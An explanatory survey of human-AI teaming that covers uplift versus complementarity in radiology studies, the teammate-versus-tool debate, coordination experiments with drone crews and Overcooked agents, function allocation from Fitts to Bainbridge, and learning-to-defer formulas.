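# Human-AI teaming: dividing the work, augmenting or replacing people, and evaluating the joint team

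## What is a human-AI team, and when does it succeed?

Human-AI teaming is the design goal of having people and AI systems do a task jointly, ideally better than either would do it alone. The people may be doctors, programmers or warehouse managers. The AI may be anything from a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray to an agent that carries out a long assignment by itself. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, describe the parties as "working interdependently toward shared objectives". A stricter definition, in the literature review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, requires people to recognise the AI as a team member with a role of its own. For measuring results, it is enough to define a human-AI team more loosely, as one or more people and one or more AI systems judged by their joint output on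 a shared task.

A radiologist and an image classifier (a program that sorts images into categories, such as fracture or no fracture) make a small team of this kind. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists read 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. The radiologists first read the images unaided. Eight weeks later they read them again in a new order, with boxes that a commercial AI tool had drawn around likely fractures. The radiologists alone correctly judged whether an examination contained a fracture 83.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.8% for the AI alone and 90.7% for the radiologists with the AI.

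The AI helped the radiologists even though it was the weaker reader. It missed 80 of the 206 fractures, about twice as many as the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms per examination. But its false alarms seem to have fallen largely in different places from the radiologists', so when it drew no box around a suspicious shadow, that was a useful hint that the shadow was not a fracture. When radiologists changed their verdict on an image, they moved towards the AI's answer about three times in four, and 83% of those moves were correct.

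### Uplift and complementarity

The study yields three scores, and most of the arguments about human-AI teams turn on which of them one compares. Two are baselines: *human alone* is the person doing the task without the AI, and *AI alone* is the AI doing it without the person. The third is the team's score. Writing H, A and T for the three,

uplift = T − H

complementarity: T > max(H, A)

Uplift is how much better the person does with the AI than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the team has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

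A team can easily do better than the person alone without doing better than the AI alone. Suppose that on 100 cases a person alone gets 70 right, an AI alone gets 85, and the person with the AI's advice gets 80. A study that compared only the person with and without help would report an uplift of 10 cases and call it a success, but the AI alone would have got 5 more right than the team. This could happen if the person overruled the AI correctly 4 times and wrongly 9 times.

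Real cases are similar. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), eleven radiologists read scans with 69.8% accuracy alone and 74.3% with a model's support, while the model alone reached 82.4%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, compared the same three measures across seven clinical studies and found complementarity in three. Two of the seven appear below, a knee study that used a simulated AI and a spine study that used a real one on only 12 images.

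| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| Fractures in children (Pauling and colleagues) | 83.4 | 74.8 | 90.7 | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| Brain tumours (*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*) | 69.8 | 82.4 | 74.3 | +4.5 | −8.1 |
| Knee MRI (Campagner and colleagues) | 76 | 80 | 77 | +1 | −3 |
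| Spinal X-rays (Campagner and colleagues) | 79 | 78 | 88 | +9 | +9 |

Every row shows uplift, but only the fracture and spine rows show complementarity, which requires that the human and the AI make different mistakes and that someone can tell which of them is wrong. Uplift is generally more common than complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that, on average, the team did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

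"Augmentation" can mean either an actual improvement or the intention to help people. Vaccaro and colleagues use it in the first sense, calling uplift "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also uses "augmentation" for the point at which an AI becomes good enough to help. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) uses the second sense, describing "intelligence augmentation" as the idea that machines should assist people in their own aims, whether or not the pair outperforms both members. So a company can design a product to augment people without producing any uplift. From here on, *uplift* means the measured gain, and *augmentation* means only the design goal of using AI to extend what people can do while they remain part of the task. The opposite goal is *replacement*,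 where the AI does the task without the person.

The baselines also need care, because the "human alone" score depends on which people are tested. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, gave the same program to junior and senior intensive-care doctors looking for air trapped around the lung. The juniors' sensitivity (the share of real cases they caught) rose from 46.8% to 57.3%, still below the program's own 61.0%. The seniors already caught more cases than the program did, and their sensitivity barely changed, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 90.9% to 95.6%.

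A person or AI working "alone" can still have tools. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of stock ordering, the person, the language model and the team all worked from the output of a conventional operations-research algorithm. The team scored about 10% above the person or the model alone, whichever did better. The study therefore tested adding a language model to a person who already had software.

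### Four common arrangements

Teams divide the work in different ways, and their scores vary with the division. In the second half of the brain-tumour study, the researchers reversed the arrangement and gave the model the radiologists' input. Accuracy was 84.1%, slightly above the model alone and almost ten points above the radiologists with the model's help. The small gain over the model alone could be chance, but the difference between the two arrangements is hard to dismiss.

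In by far the most studied arrangement, the AI gives its answer, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation, and the person makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed worked this way. Designers can vary when the person sees the AI's answer. In the seven clinical studies above, clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists reading the children's X-rays looked at the AI's boxes first. The typical failures are over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

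A second arrangement routes each case to either the person or the AI. The AI might decide the cases where it is confident and hand the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. Only one of them judges each case, so nobody has to reconcile two opinions, which can be an advantage. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated those predictions as independent of their own information. It concludes that unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, the best design sends a case either to the human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance.

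People and AI can also share a workspace, where each adds to and revises the same object, such as a document, a design or a body of code. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* is a modest example. Three radiologists wrote reports on 50 chest X-rays twice, once in free text with every AI feature switched off and once with help from a model that handles both images and text. Because the output is a piece of writing, marking it right or wrong doesn't fully assess it, and it may be hard to tell afterwards what the radiologist contributed and what the model did.

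Finally, the AI can act while a person supervises. For example, a software agent changes a program and a developer reviews the result, or an automated process runs until an operator steps in. The person sees only part of the work, and their contribution depends on noticing when something has gone wrong. In any of these arrangements, deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines is called function allocation.

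### Where the idea came from

People wanted human-AI teams before any AI could make them work. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking and reported an informal one he had made of himself in the spring and summer of 1957. He had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then a few seconds seeing what they meant. Worse, he noticed that he had been choosing what to work on largely by whether the clerical labour was feasible.

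Licklider acknowledged that this sample of one was inadequate, but he used it to argue that a machine could do most of a thinker's daily work better. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle the very unlikely situations that the program had no routine for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. He also expected it to attempt some diagnosis and pattern recognition, in a "clearly secondary" role. Machines are now sometimes better than people at diagnosis from images.

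Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close dependence. He contrasted it with tools that extend a person's arm or eye, and with partial automation, where the remaining operators do whatever engineers could not automate. He was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking, and proposed the partnership for the "fairly long interim" before that. A study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

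Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated human capability as something to design. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it as their needs require, and solve it. Its example was an architect designing a building at a large computer-driven screen, with the machine acting as a clerk. Engelbart treated the person and their tools, language, methods and training as one system, in which some processes happen in the person, some in the tools, and many in a combination of the two. On this view, better training or notation might improve the system as much as a better computer.

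Both men measured success against the person working unaided. Licklider predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone", a gain now called uplift. There was little reason to ask about complementarity while no computer could do the whole job, and the AI-alone baseline became important only when machines could. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by always following it, and that it is then unclear, leaving aside ethical and legal considerations, why the person is there.

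### Aims other than accuracy

People may judge a team by how much work it gets through as well as by its accuracy. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans each radiologist handled per month nearly doubled, diagnostic speed held steady, and patient mortality did not change. Mortality is a coarse check on accuracy because many other things affect whether a patient survives, but a hospital short of radiologists could reasonably count this as success even without a gain in accuracy. Sometimes detection and workload both improve, as in a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening included in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. In that trial, AI support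 raised detection from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000 while the workload fell by 44.3%.

The calculation can include the cost of consulting a person. In an experiment with chest X-rays, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) sets a fixed charge *c* for every case that involves a radiologist, with or without the AI, and no charge for a case the AI handles alone. If errors and money are measured on the same scale, consulting a radiologist is worthwhile only when it reduces the expected error by more than *c*. A team can therefore be complementary on every case but cost more than it is worth on most of them.

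The safety of a human-AI team depends on which mistakes it still makes. Intussusception, which mostly affects small children, occurs when one part of the bowel slides into another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists with AI help correctly ruled out the condition in 93% of the children who didn't have it, compared with 77.1% when they worked unaided and 81.7% for the AI alone. By that measure the team was complementary. But with AI help the radiologists caught only 47.6% of the real cases, while the AI alone caught 81.7%, and missed cases are the main worry in a screening test.

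Learning is harder to detect from the three scores, because researchers usually measure the human-alone baseline only once. That baseline changes if people lose skill by relying on the AI or gain skill from seeing their errors corrected. Gonzalez and colleagues list the erosion of human judgment among the risks of deploying AI without a clear plan for how people will work with it.

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that an AI cannot bear responsibility for the result, so people should set the constraints and sign off on consequential decisions. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that complementarity is only a relative standard. An unskilled person and a poor AI can meet it and still perform badly, as long as they do slightly better together than either does alone. A team can also meet it on average while its errors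 fall more heavily on one group of patients, or while monitoring the AI exhausts the person. Where the law or professional ethics rules out full automation, a team that scores below the AI alone can still be the best available option.

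## Is an AI system a teammate or a tool?

Whether designers think of an AI system as a teammate or a tool affects how they build it, though evaluators can measure the joint team's score without settling the question. Designers who see a teammate will want the AI to volunteer information and adjust to the people around it, while those who see a tool will want clear displays and a reliable way to stop it. Research on human teams has identified things that members do for one another. Current AI agents do some of these well and others badly, so the word "teammate" is only partly accurate, and it can mislead people about who is responsible.

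### What team members do for one another

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written with military operations in mind, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have a role and who come together for a particular goal. Members are interdependent when each needs something from the others, as a pilot and a navigator do. The radiologists in the children's X-ray study used the boxes drawn by the fracture detector, but nothing they did changed where it drew them, so they and the detector were not interdependent. A programming agent that has to ask a developer which of two designs to build comes closer to interdependence, because each sometimes waits for the other.

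*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with the Basic Compact, a commitment to work together towards shared goals. This usually unspoken agreement includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may stop following the ordinary rules of the road but turns on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers. AI agents readily take on an assigned goal but are less dependable about giving warning. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that an AI in unfamiliar conditions may fail silently and with high confidence.

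Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and people work to maintain it. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed, so he called that person to check. Language models can now build common ground as people do in conversation, by restating an assignment and asking about an ambiguous instruction. But an agent that records a warning halfway down a long log can't tell whether anyone has noticed it, and may not check.

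A *shared mental model* is a consistent understanding, across the team, of the equipment, the task, the teamwork and one another's abilities. Basketball players rely on one when they pass to where a teammate is about to be. The National Academies committee cites evidence that human teams perform better when their members' models are similar and accurate. The committee thought an AI would need a very deep model of its human teammates to coordinate like a basketball team, including how each person varies from day to day, and called this "likely an optimistic goal". The benefit of shared mental models is less certain for human-AI teams. In their 2024 review, *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues found no study that had quantitatively linked these models to a human-AI team's performance.

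Team members also have to be able to predict one another. Klein and colleagues give the example of flight management systems on commercial jets, which often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also note that an agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. Agents built on language models are especially hard to predict because they can take different steps in response to the same request. They can explain what they did, but Gonzalez and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact may be incomplete or misleading.

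Finally, teammates can redirect one another as conditions change. People can already redirect present systems fairly well. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an Air Force system in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays". The operator can change any part of a play while it is under way, and the software reassigns the vehicles accordingly. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) treats people's ability to redirect the machine as one of two fundamentals, the other being that they can see what it is doing and will do next. In a human team the redirecting goes both ways, but few organisations would let an AI do much more than prompt a person to reconsider.

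Klein and colleagues turn all this into ten challenges for machines. Besides entering a Basic Compact and being predictable and directable, an agent should model its partners' intentions, show its own, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, plan jointly, help direct attention and limit the effort of coordinating. As an example of badly managed attention, they describe automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits, and then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually respond with an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late.

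In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They imagined that some agents might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does, with a literal-minded grasp of language. Language models now have a better grasp of language than that, but it still seems hard for an AI to recognise that a partner is struggling, or to speak up when it is near its own limits.

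### The case for tools

*Hitting the Books*, an extract from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's book on human-centred AI, quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so human teams may find them untrustworthy and reject them. They also argued that calling a robot a teammate does harm, because people then treat it as if it can fill a human role and react badly when it falls short. Nass's own experiments at Stanford had shown that people respond socially to computers designed to be like humans.

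Shneiderman's own objection to calling AI a teammate starts with responsibility. Computers are never legally or morally liable, so calling them partners can obscure who is responsible. Neil Armstrong had a lot of automation to help him land on the Moon, but he was in charge, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. Shneiderman approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", which makes clear that a person is flying them.

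Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor produces worse designs, because it encourages engineers to imitate people instead of using what computers are good at. One group working on a rescue robot had it send its operators text messages describing what its camera was "seeing", when the video would have given them more information faster. He prefers the da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon guides from a console, and the Bloomberg terminal, a dense display of financial data for which more than 300,000 users pay $20,000 a year. He calls such machines "tele-bots" or "supertools". Many are both highly automated and under close human control, so he thinks designers need not trade one for the other. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) applies the same preference to decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole, where he wants people to steer AI rather than accept control by algorithms they cannot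 see.

His remaining argument, that the human operators are the creative force and that scientific papers always have human authors, is less convincing now. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) opens with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of how far AI has come in digital work, and contrasts this with household robots, which still can't do the dishes.

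The National Academies committee agrees with Shneiderman that giving an AI human-like features is misleading. But it holds that "teammate" implies neither humanness nor equal standing, since people and animals make good teams. The word also leaves open who is in command, since a flight crew is a team even though it has a captain. This argument addresses the worry about control better than the worry about responsibility, because a captain can share blame with a human co-pilot but not with an AI system.

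The wing-icing case is a fair reply to Shneiderman on design, because the crew needed the automation to alert them at the right moment, as a teammate would. *Coactive Design* (2010) makes the more general argument that designers should first work out how the people and the machine will depend on each other, then use that to decide which autonomous abilities to build. Others prefer a different word. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick". An article in Communications of the ACM defends "co-pilot" because the pilot assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's duties and keeps ultimate responsibility.

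The question is partly about words, but experiments can test whether the label changes behaviour. In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) told some pairs of crew members that their third colleague was a person in another place and told others that it was a synthetic agent, though it was always a person. In preliminary observations, crews told they had a synthetic colleague ignored it and sent it terser messages. Schmutz and colleagues describe a similar deception, in which participants who thought they had worked with an AI reported that it got in the way of shared understanding. These participants seem to have expected too little of a machine teammate, although Groom and Nass feared that people would expect too much. Low expectations, rather than anything the AI does, may cause some of the trouble in mixed teams.

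### Drone crews with an artificial member

The longest-running experiments on teamwork itself use a simulated drone. In the set-up Cooke describes, three operators must coordinate over headsets or text chat to steer the aircraft and photograph targets. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew to see how all-human crews differ from those with an artificial member.

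The artificial member could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but according to the National Academies' account, it failed at coordination because it did not anticipate what its human teammates would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on the targets. The people also adopted the agent's habits, until coordination broke down across the whole crew. Schmutz and colleagues report that mixed crews coordinated and performed worse than both expert and novice human crews, and that members of the mixed crews volunteered and requested less information.

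*Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* recounts that crews with an artificial agent communicated more rigidly, which hurt them when they met unexpected barriers. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote ship operations, also concludes from these studies that mixed human-AI crews struggle to reorganise when something new happens.

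These agents predate modern language models, and one built today would have a much better command of English. But they failed mostly at timing the information they shared, and a larger vocabulary doesn't by itself enable an agent to judge when a colleague needs something. In the same programme, a synthetic teammate that modelled good coordination could subtly coach the rest of the crew, and this kind of coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitations. Training the people also helped, especially in the weaker crews.

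Schmutz and colleagues also found, in other settings, that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. In one video-game study, replacing a person with an AI led to more coordination failures, and the remaining people tried less hard, especially in teams of low or medium skill. In a simulated emergency, mixed teams did worst and all-AI teams did best. Trust tends to grow over time in human teams, but trust in an AI teammate tends to fall because people overestimate the AI at first.

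These results are discouraging, but the evidence is limited. Schmutz and colleagues found only two studies of how the mix of people and AIs affects a team, and one of those was the deception experiment, in which every "AI" was a person. They also think many of the AI teammates in these experiments were really tools, so it is unclear whether the studies tested teaming at all. Most of the work predates the field experiments with generative AI.

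### Cooking with strangers

A second line of experiments tests how an AI should learn to work with people it has never met. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The pair earns 20 points per soup.

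Researchers had trained superb players of competitive games through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues explain why the method is safer in competition than in cooperation. Suppose an agent plans for a perfect opponent and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the same assumption can lead the agent to pick a move worth 8 points with a perfect partner but only 1 point if the partner makes a mistake. Self-play gives the agent no practice with imperfect human partners.

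Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. One type had learned by self-play and another by playing with a population of other agents. A third had practised with a model that imitated human players, which the researchers built from roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. This human-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the rest. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data had usually settled on one direction of travel, and they kept colliding with people coming from the opposite direction until the person gave way.

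The advantage of human data was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, so the human did most of the adapting. Another explanation they suggested, but had not tested, was that an agent that had to cope with any kitchen, instead of memorising one, might have to learn habits general enough to suit people too.

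Later work largely supported that. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues found that varying only the kitchens during self-play made agents better partners for people. Zhang and colleagues then varied the training partners as well, all of them AI agents. In their test, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Varying the setting alone worked less well in a simpler foraging game, where an agent trained that way scored about half as much as the new one when both the place and the partner were unfamiliar.

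Zhang and colleagues' method includes making the agent predict what the game will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without predicting its partner. They could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, so the agent had learned a rudimentary model of its teammate that nobody had programmed. Klein and colleagues worried that people would find an adaptive machine hard to predict. The ratings showed no sign of this, though a game of 200 steps may be too short to reveal it.

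An AI agent can move well without sharing its human partner's goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to make tomato soup. The agent had practised with partners who made onion soup, so it kept adding onions, and the pair produced worthless mixtures. Human-AI pairs may also fail to improve over time as human pairs do. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs started without a strategy and improved over repeated rounds. People with an AI partner shifted towards delivering the dishes themselves, but the pair's score stayed flat.

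The scores also show why good teamwork need not produce complementarity. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people averaged a higher score in the ring-shaped kitchen with one of four agents than with an expert human partner. But in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested 40 people, human-AI pairs generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents, partly because some participants had little experience of the game. So a person may do better with an AI than with another person, while two AIs would do better still.

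### Reasoning, memory and attention

A low score shows that a team has failed but not where. Gonzalez and colleagues' framework is meant to help locate the failure. They draw on research on collective intelligence, which treats a group as having some of the same functions as a single mind, and examine how people and AI contribute to each function.

*Reasoning* covers how the team interprets information, weighs competing values and reaches a decision. An AI can keep track of stated objectives, propose alternatives and play devil's advocate, while people supply context and decide which trade-offs are acceptable. *Memory* includes what psychologists call transactive memory, the members' knowledge of who knows what. An AI can retrieve an old decision or point to the colleague who has dealt with a problem before. But much practical know-how is never written down, and an AI can present outdated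 or invented information with confidence, so someone has to check the source.

*Attention* covers what the team monitors and prioritizes. Software can scan without tiring, while people are better at noticing a weak or odd signal whose meaning depends on the situation. Too many alerts wear people out, though, and if the alerts are reliable, people may stop looking for problems themselves. Gonzalez and colleagues add a layer called meta-coordination, the rules about who decides, when to escalate a problem and how to confirm that a message has arrived. They propose that people design these rules and that the AI help the team follow them.

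In the drone crews, the synthetic teammate had information that the others needed, so the crew's memory was adequate. The failure was one of attention, since the information did not reach the right person at the right time. A larger store of knowledge would not have helped, but a rule about when to send each item might have.

Gonzalez and colleagues place AI systems along a range from tool to teammate, according to how adaptive they are and whether they wait for requests or act on their own initiative. They think the right amount of initiative depends on the task. For decisions that involve values or safety, they think the AI should be an adviser that organises information and points out inconsistencies. For other tasks, it might raise alerts or route messages without being asked, provided that people keep oversight. The same model could then be a tool for one task and closer to a teammate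 for another.

The framework synthesizes existing findings without adding new data, and it doesn't predict how much a team would gain by fixing any one function. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Their lists of what people and machines do well may also need frequent revision. For example, they write that people can improvise when plans collapse, but that AI coordination is brittle in unforeseen situations, which may be true only of current systems.

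## How should work be divided between people and AI?

Attempts to list what people and machines each do well began with air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), ten psychologists advised an American board that was planning a new control system. They thought people were better than existing machines at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience, exercising judgment, and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. They thought machines were better at acting fast and with great force, doing routine work, computing, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once. The human eye, for example, can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters disoriented blindfolded pilots and then showed them their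 instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft.

The list was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it gives a simple rule for function allocation: assign each function to whichever does it better. Designers kept using versions of it for decades, probably because, unlike most alternatives, it gives a definite answer.

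Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious than that rule suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. They also doubted that people could monitor complex automatic equipment and take over when it broke down, because people with little to do get bored and sometimes fall asleep. They preferred to have machines monitor people. The railways already worked roughly this way, with people keeping the traffic moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

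The list went out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively or recognise a familiar object from any angle, but modern AI systems learn general patterns from examples, and the model in the brain-tumour study read scans more accurately than the radiologists. Designers can deal with this by remeasuring people and machines periodically. Other objections to the list are harder to answer, because they would apply even if every entry were correct.

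### What happens to the rest of the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A radiologist who gets an AI's marks on every X-ray has the new task of deciding when to believe them, and comparing unaided radiologists with unaided software would not show how well she does it. Dekker and Woods would therefore stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and automation "get along together". That is a good question, but engineers still have to choose which functions to automate, and it doesn't tell them which to choose.

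*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of chemical plants and flight decks often regarded the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people do both badly, partly because of the automation itself.

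Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plant managers tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

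Taking over from an automated system is hard because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, but one who has spent months monitoring may overshoot and make it oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant or the correction caused the problem. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and emergencies require more skill than usual.

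Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. If a process can stop safely, it should shut itself down. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of hiding a fault, as in the wing-icing case. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

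Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on studies of control rooms and cockpits, and not all of it applies to present AI. Reading an agent's code to review it is different from watching a dial that never moves. But a developer who only reviews the code may well lose the detailed knowledge of the program that comes from writing it. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills it had learned by doing the work manually, which later generations would not have.

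### Stages, levels and interdependence

Designers can automate part of a job and leave the rest to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. With the fracture detector described earlier, software did much of the analysis, but the radiologist still made the decision.

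The degrees come from an older ten-point scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

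Parasuraman and colleagues would choose a level of automation by first considering its effects on people, including mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision. This turns Bainbridge's worries into criteria for comparing designs. A hospital might accept a high level of automation for sorting images but a low one for choosing treatment, because a doctor who had stopped thinking about treatment would be slow to notice a dangerous recommendation.

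In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that levels of automation are an incomplete guide to designing a team because they largely leave out how its members depend on one another. For example, two systems could both be at level 6, but one displays its plan and reasons before it acts, while the other displays only a countdown. Only the first gives the person much basis for a veto.

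Their alternative, *Coactive Design*, turns these dependencies into requirements that each party should be able to observe, predict and direct the other. Slides from IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where the approach began, include optional dependencies as well as unavoidable ones. A delivery robot that cannot open a door needs a person to open it. The same robot could probably cross a wet floor unaided, but it would be safer if a passer-by could warn it.

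Designing for interdependence suits long, varied jobs in which people and machines keep affecting each other's work. It helps less with reading 1,000 X-rays, where each image needs one answer and the answers don't affect each other. For such work, designers can use data to answer Fitts's question again for each case.

### Sending each case to the person or the AI

Online platforms already divide content moderation by case. An algorithm removes posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). Some breast-screening programmes similarly use AI to sort mammograms.

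In the simplest form of deferral, the AI hands a case to a person when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, explain why this can go wrong. Suppose an AI that looks for melanoma is poor at recognising the rare kind that has no pigment, so it passes every suspected case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, patients would be better off with the AI's uncertain answer. The decision to hand over should therefore depend on how good the person is at that kind of case as well as how unsure the AI is.

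Madras and colleagues called their solution *learning to defer*. They train the AI to minimise the errors of the whole system, whoever makes them. Let *s* be 1 if the AI defers a case to the person and 0 if it answers the case itself, and let *c* be the cost of asking. The quantity to minimise, added up over all cases, is

(1 − *s*) × (AI's loss) + *s* × (person's loss + *c*)

Mozannar and Sontag give the simplest version, in which a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. Write *a*(*x*) for the AI's chance of being right on case *x*, and *h*(*x*) for the person's. The expected loss on that case is then

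1 − *a*(*x*) if the AI answers

1 − *h*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) if the person answers

One case's loss doesn't depend on another's, so the system minimises the total by taking the smaller of these two numbers each time. It should defer when 1 − *h*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) is less than 1 − *a*(*x*), which rearranges to

*h*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) > *a*(*x*)

The AI should defer when the person's chance of being right on this case, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds its own. An AI that is 55% likely to be right should answer if the person is 50% likely to be right. One that is 97% likely to be right should defer if the person is 99% likely to be right and there is no penalty for asking. Madras and colleagues proved that deferring below a fixed confidence threshold is correct only when the person is equally likely to be right on every case and the penalty for asking is always the same.

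The person may know things that the AI doesn't, such as how a patient looked when walking in. The AI can benefit from this knowledge without having it, as long as it learns which cases the person tends to get right.

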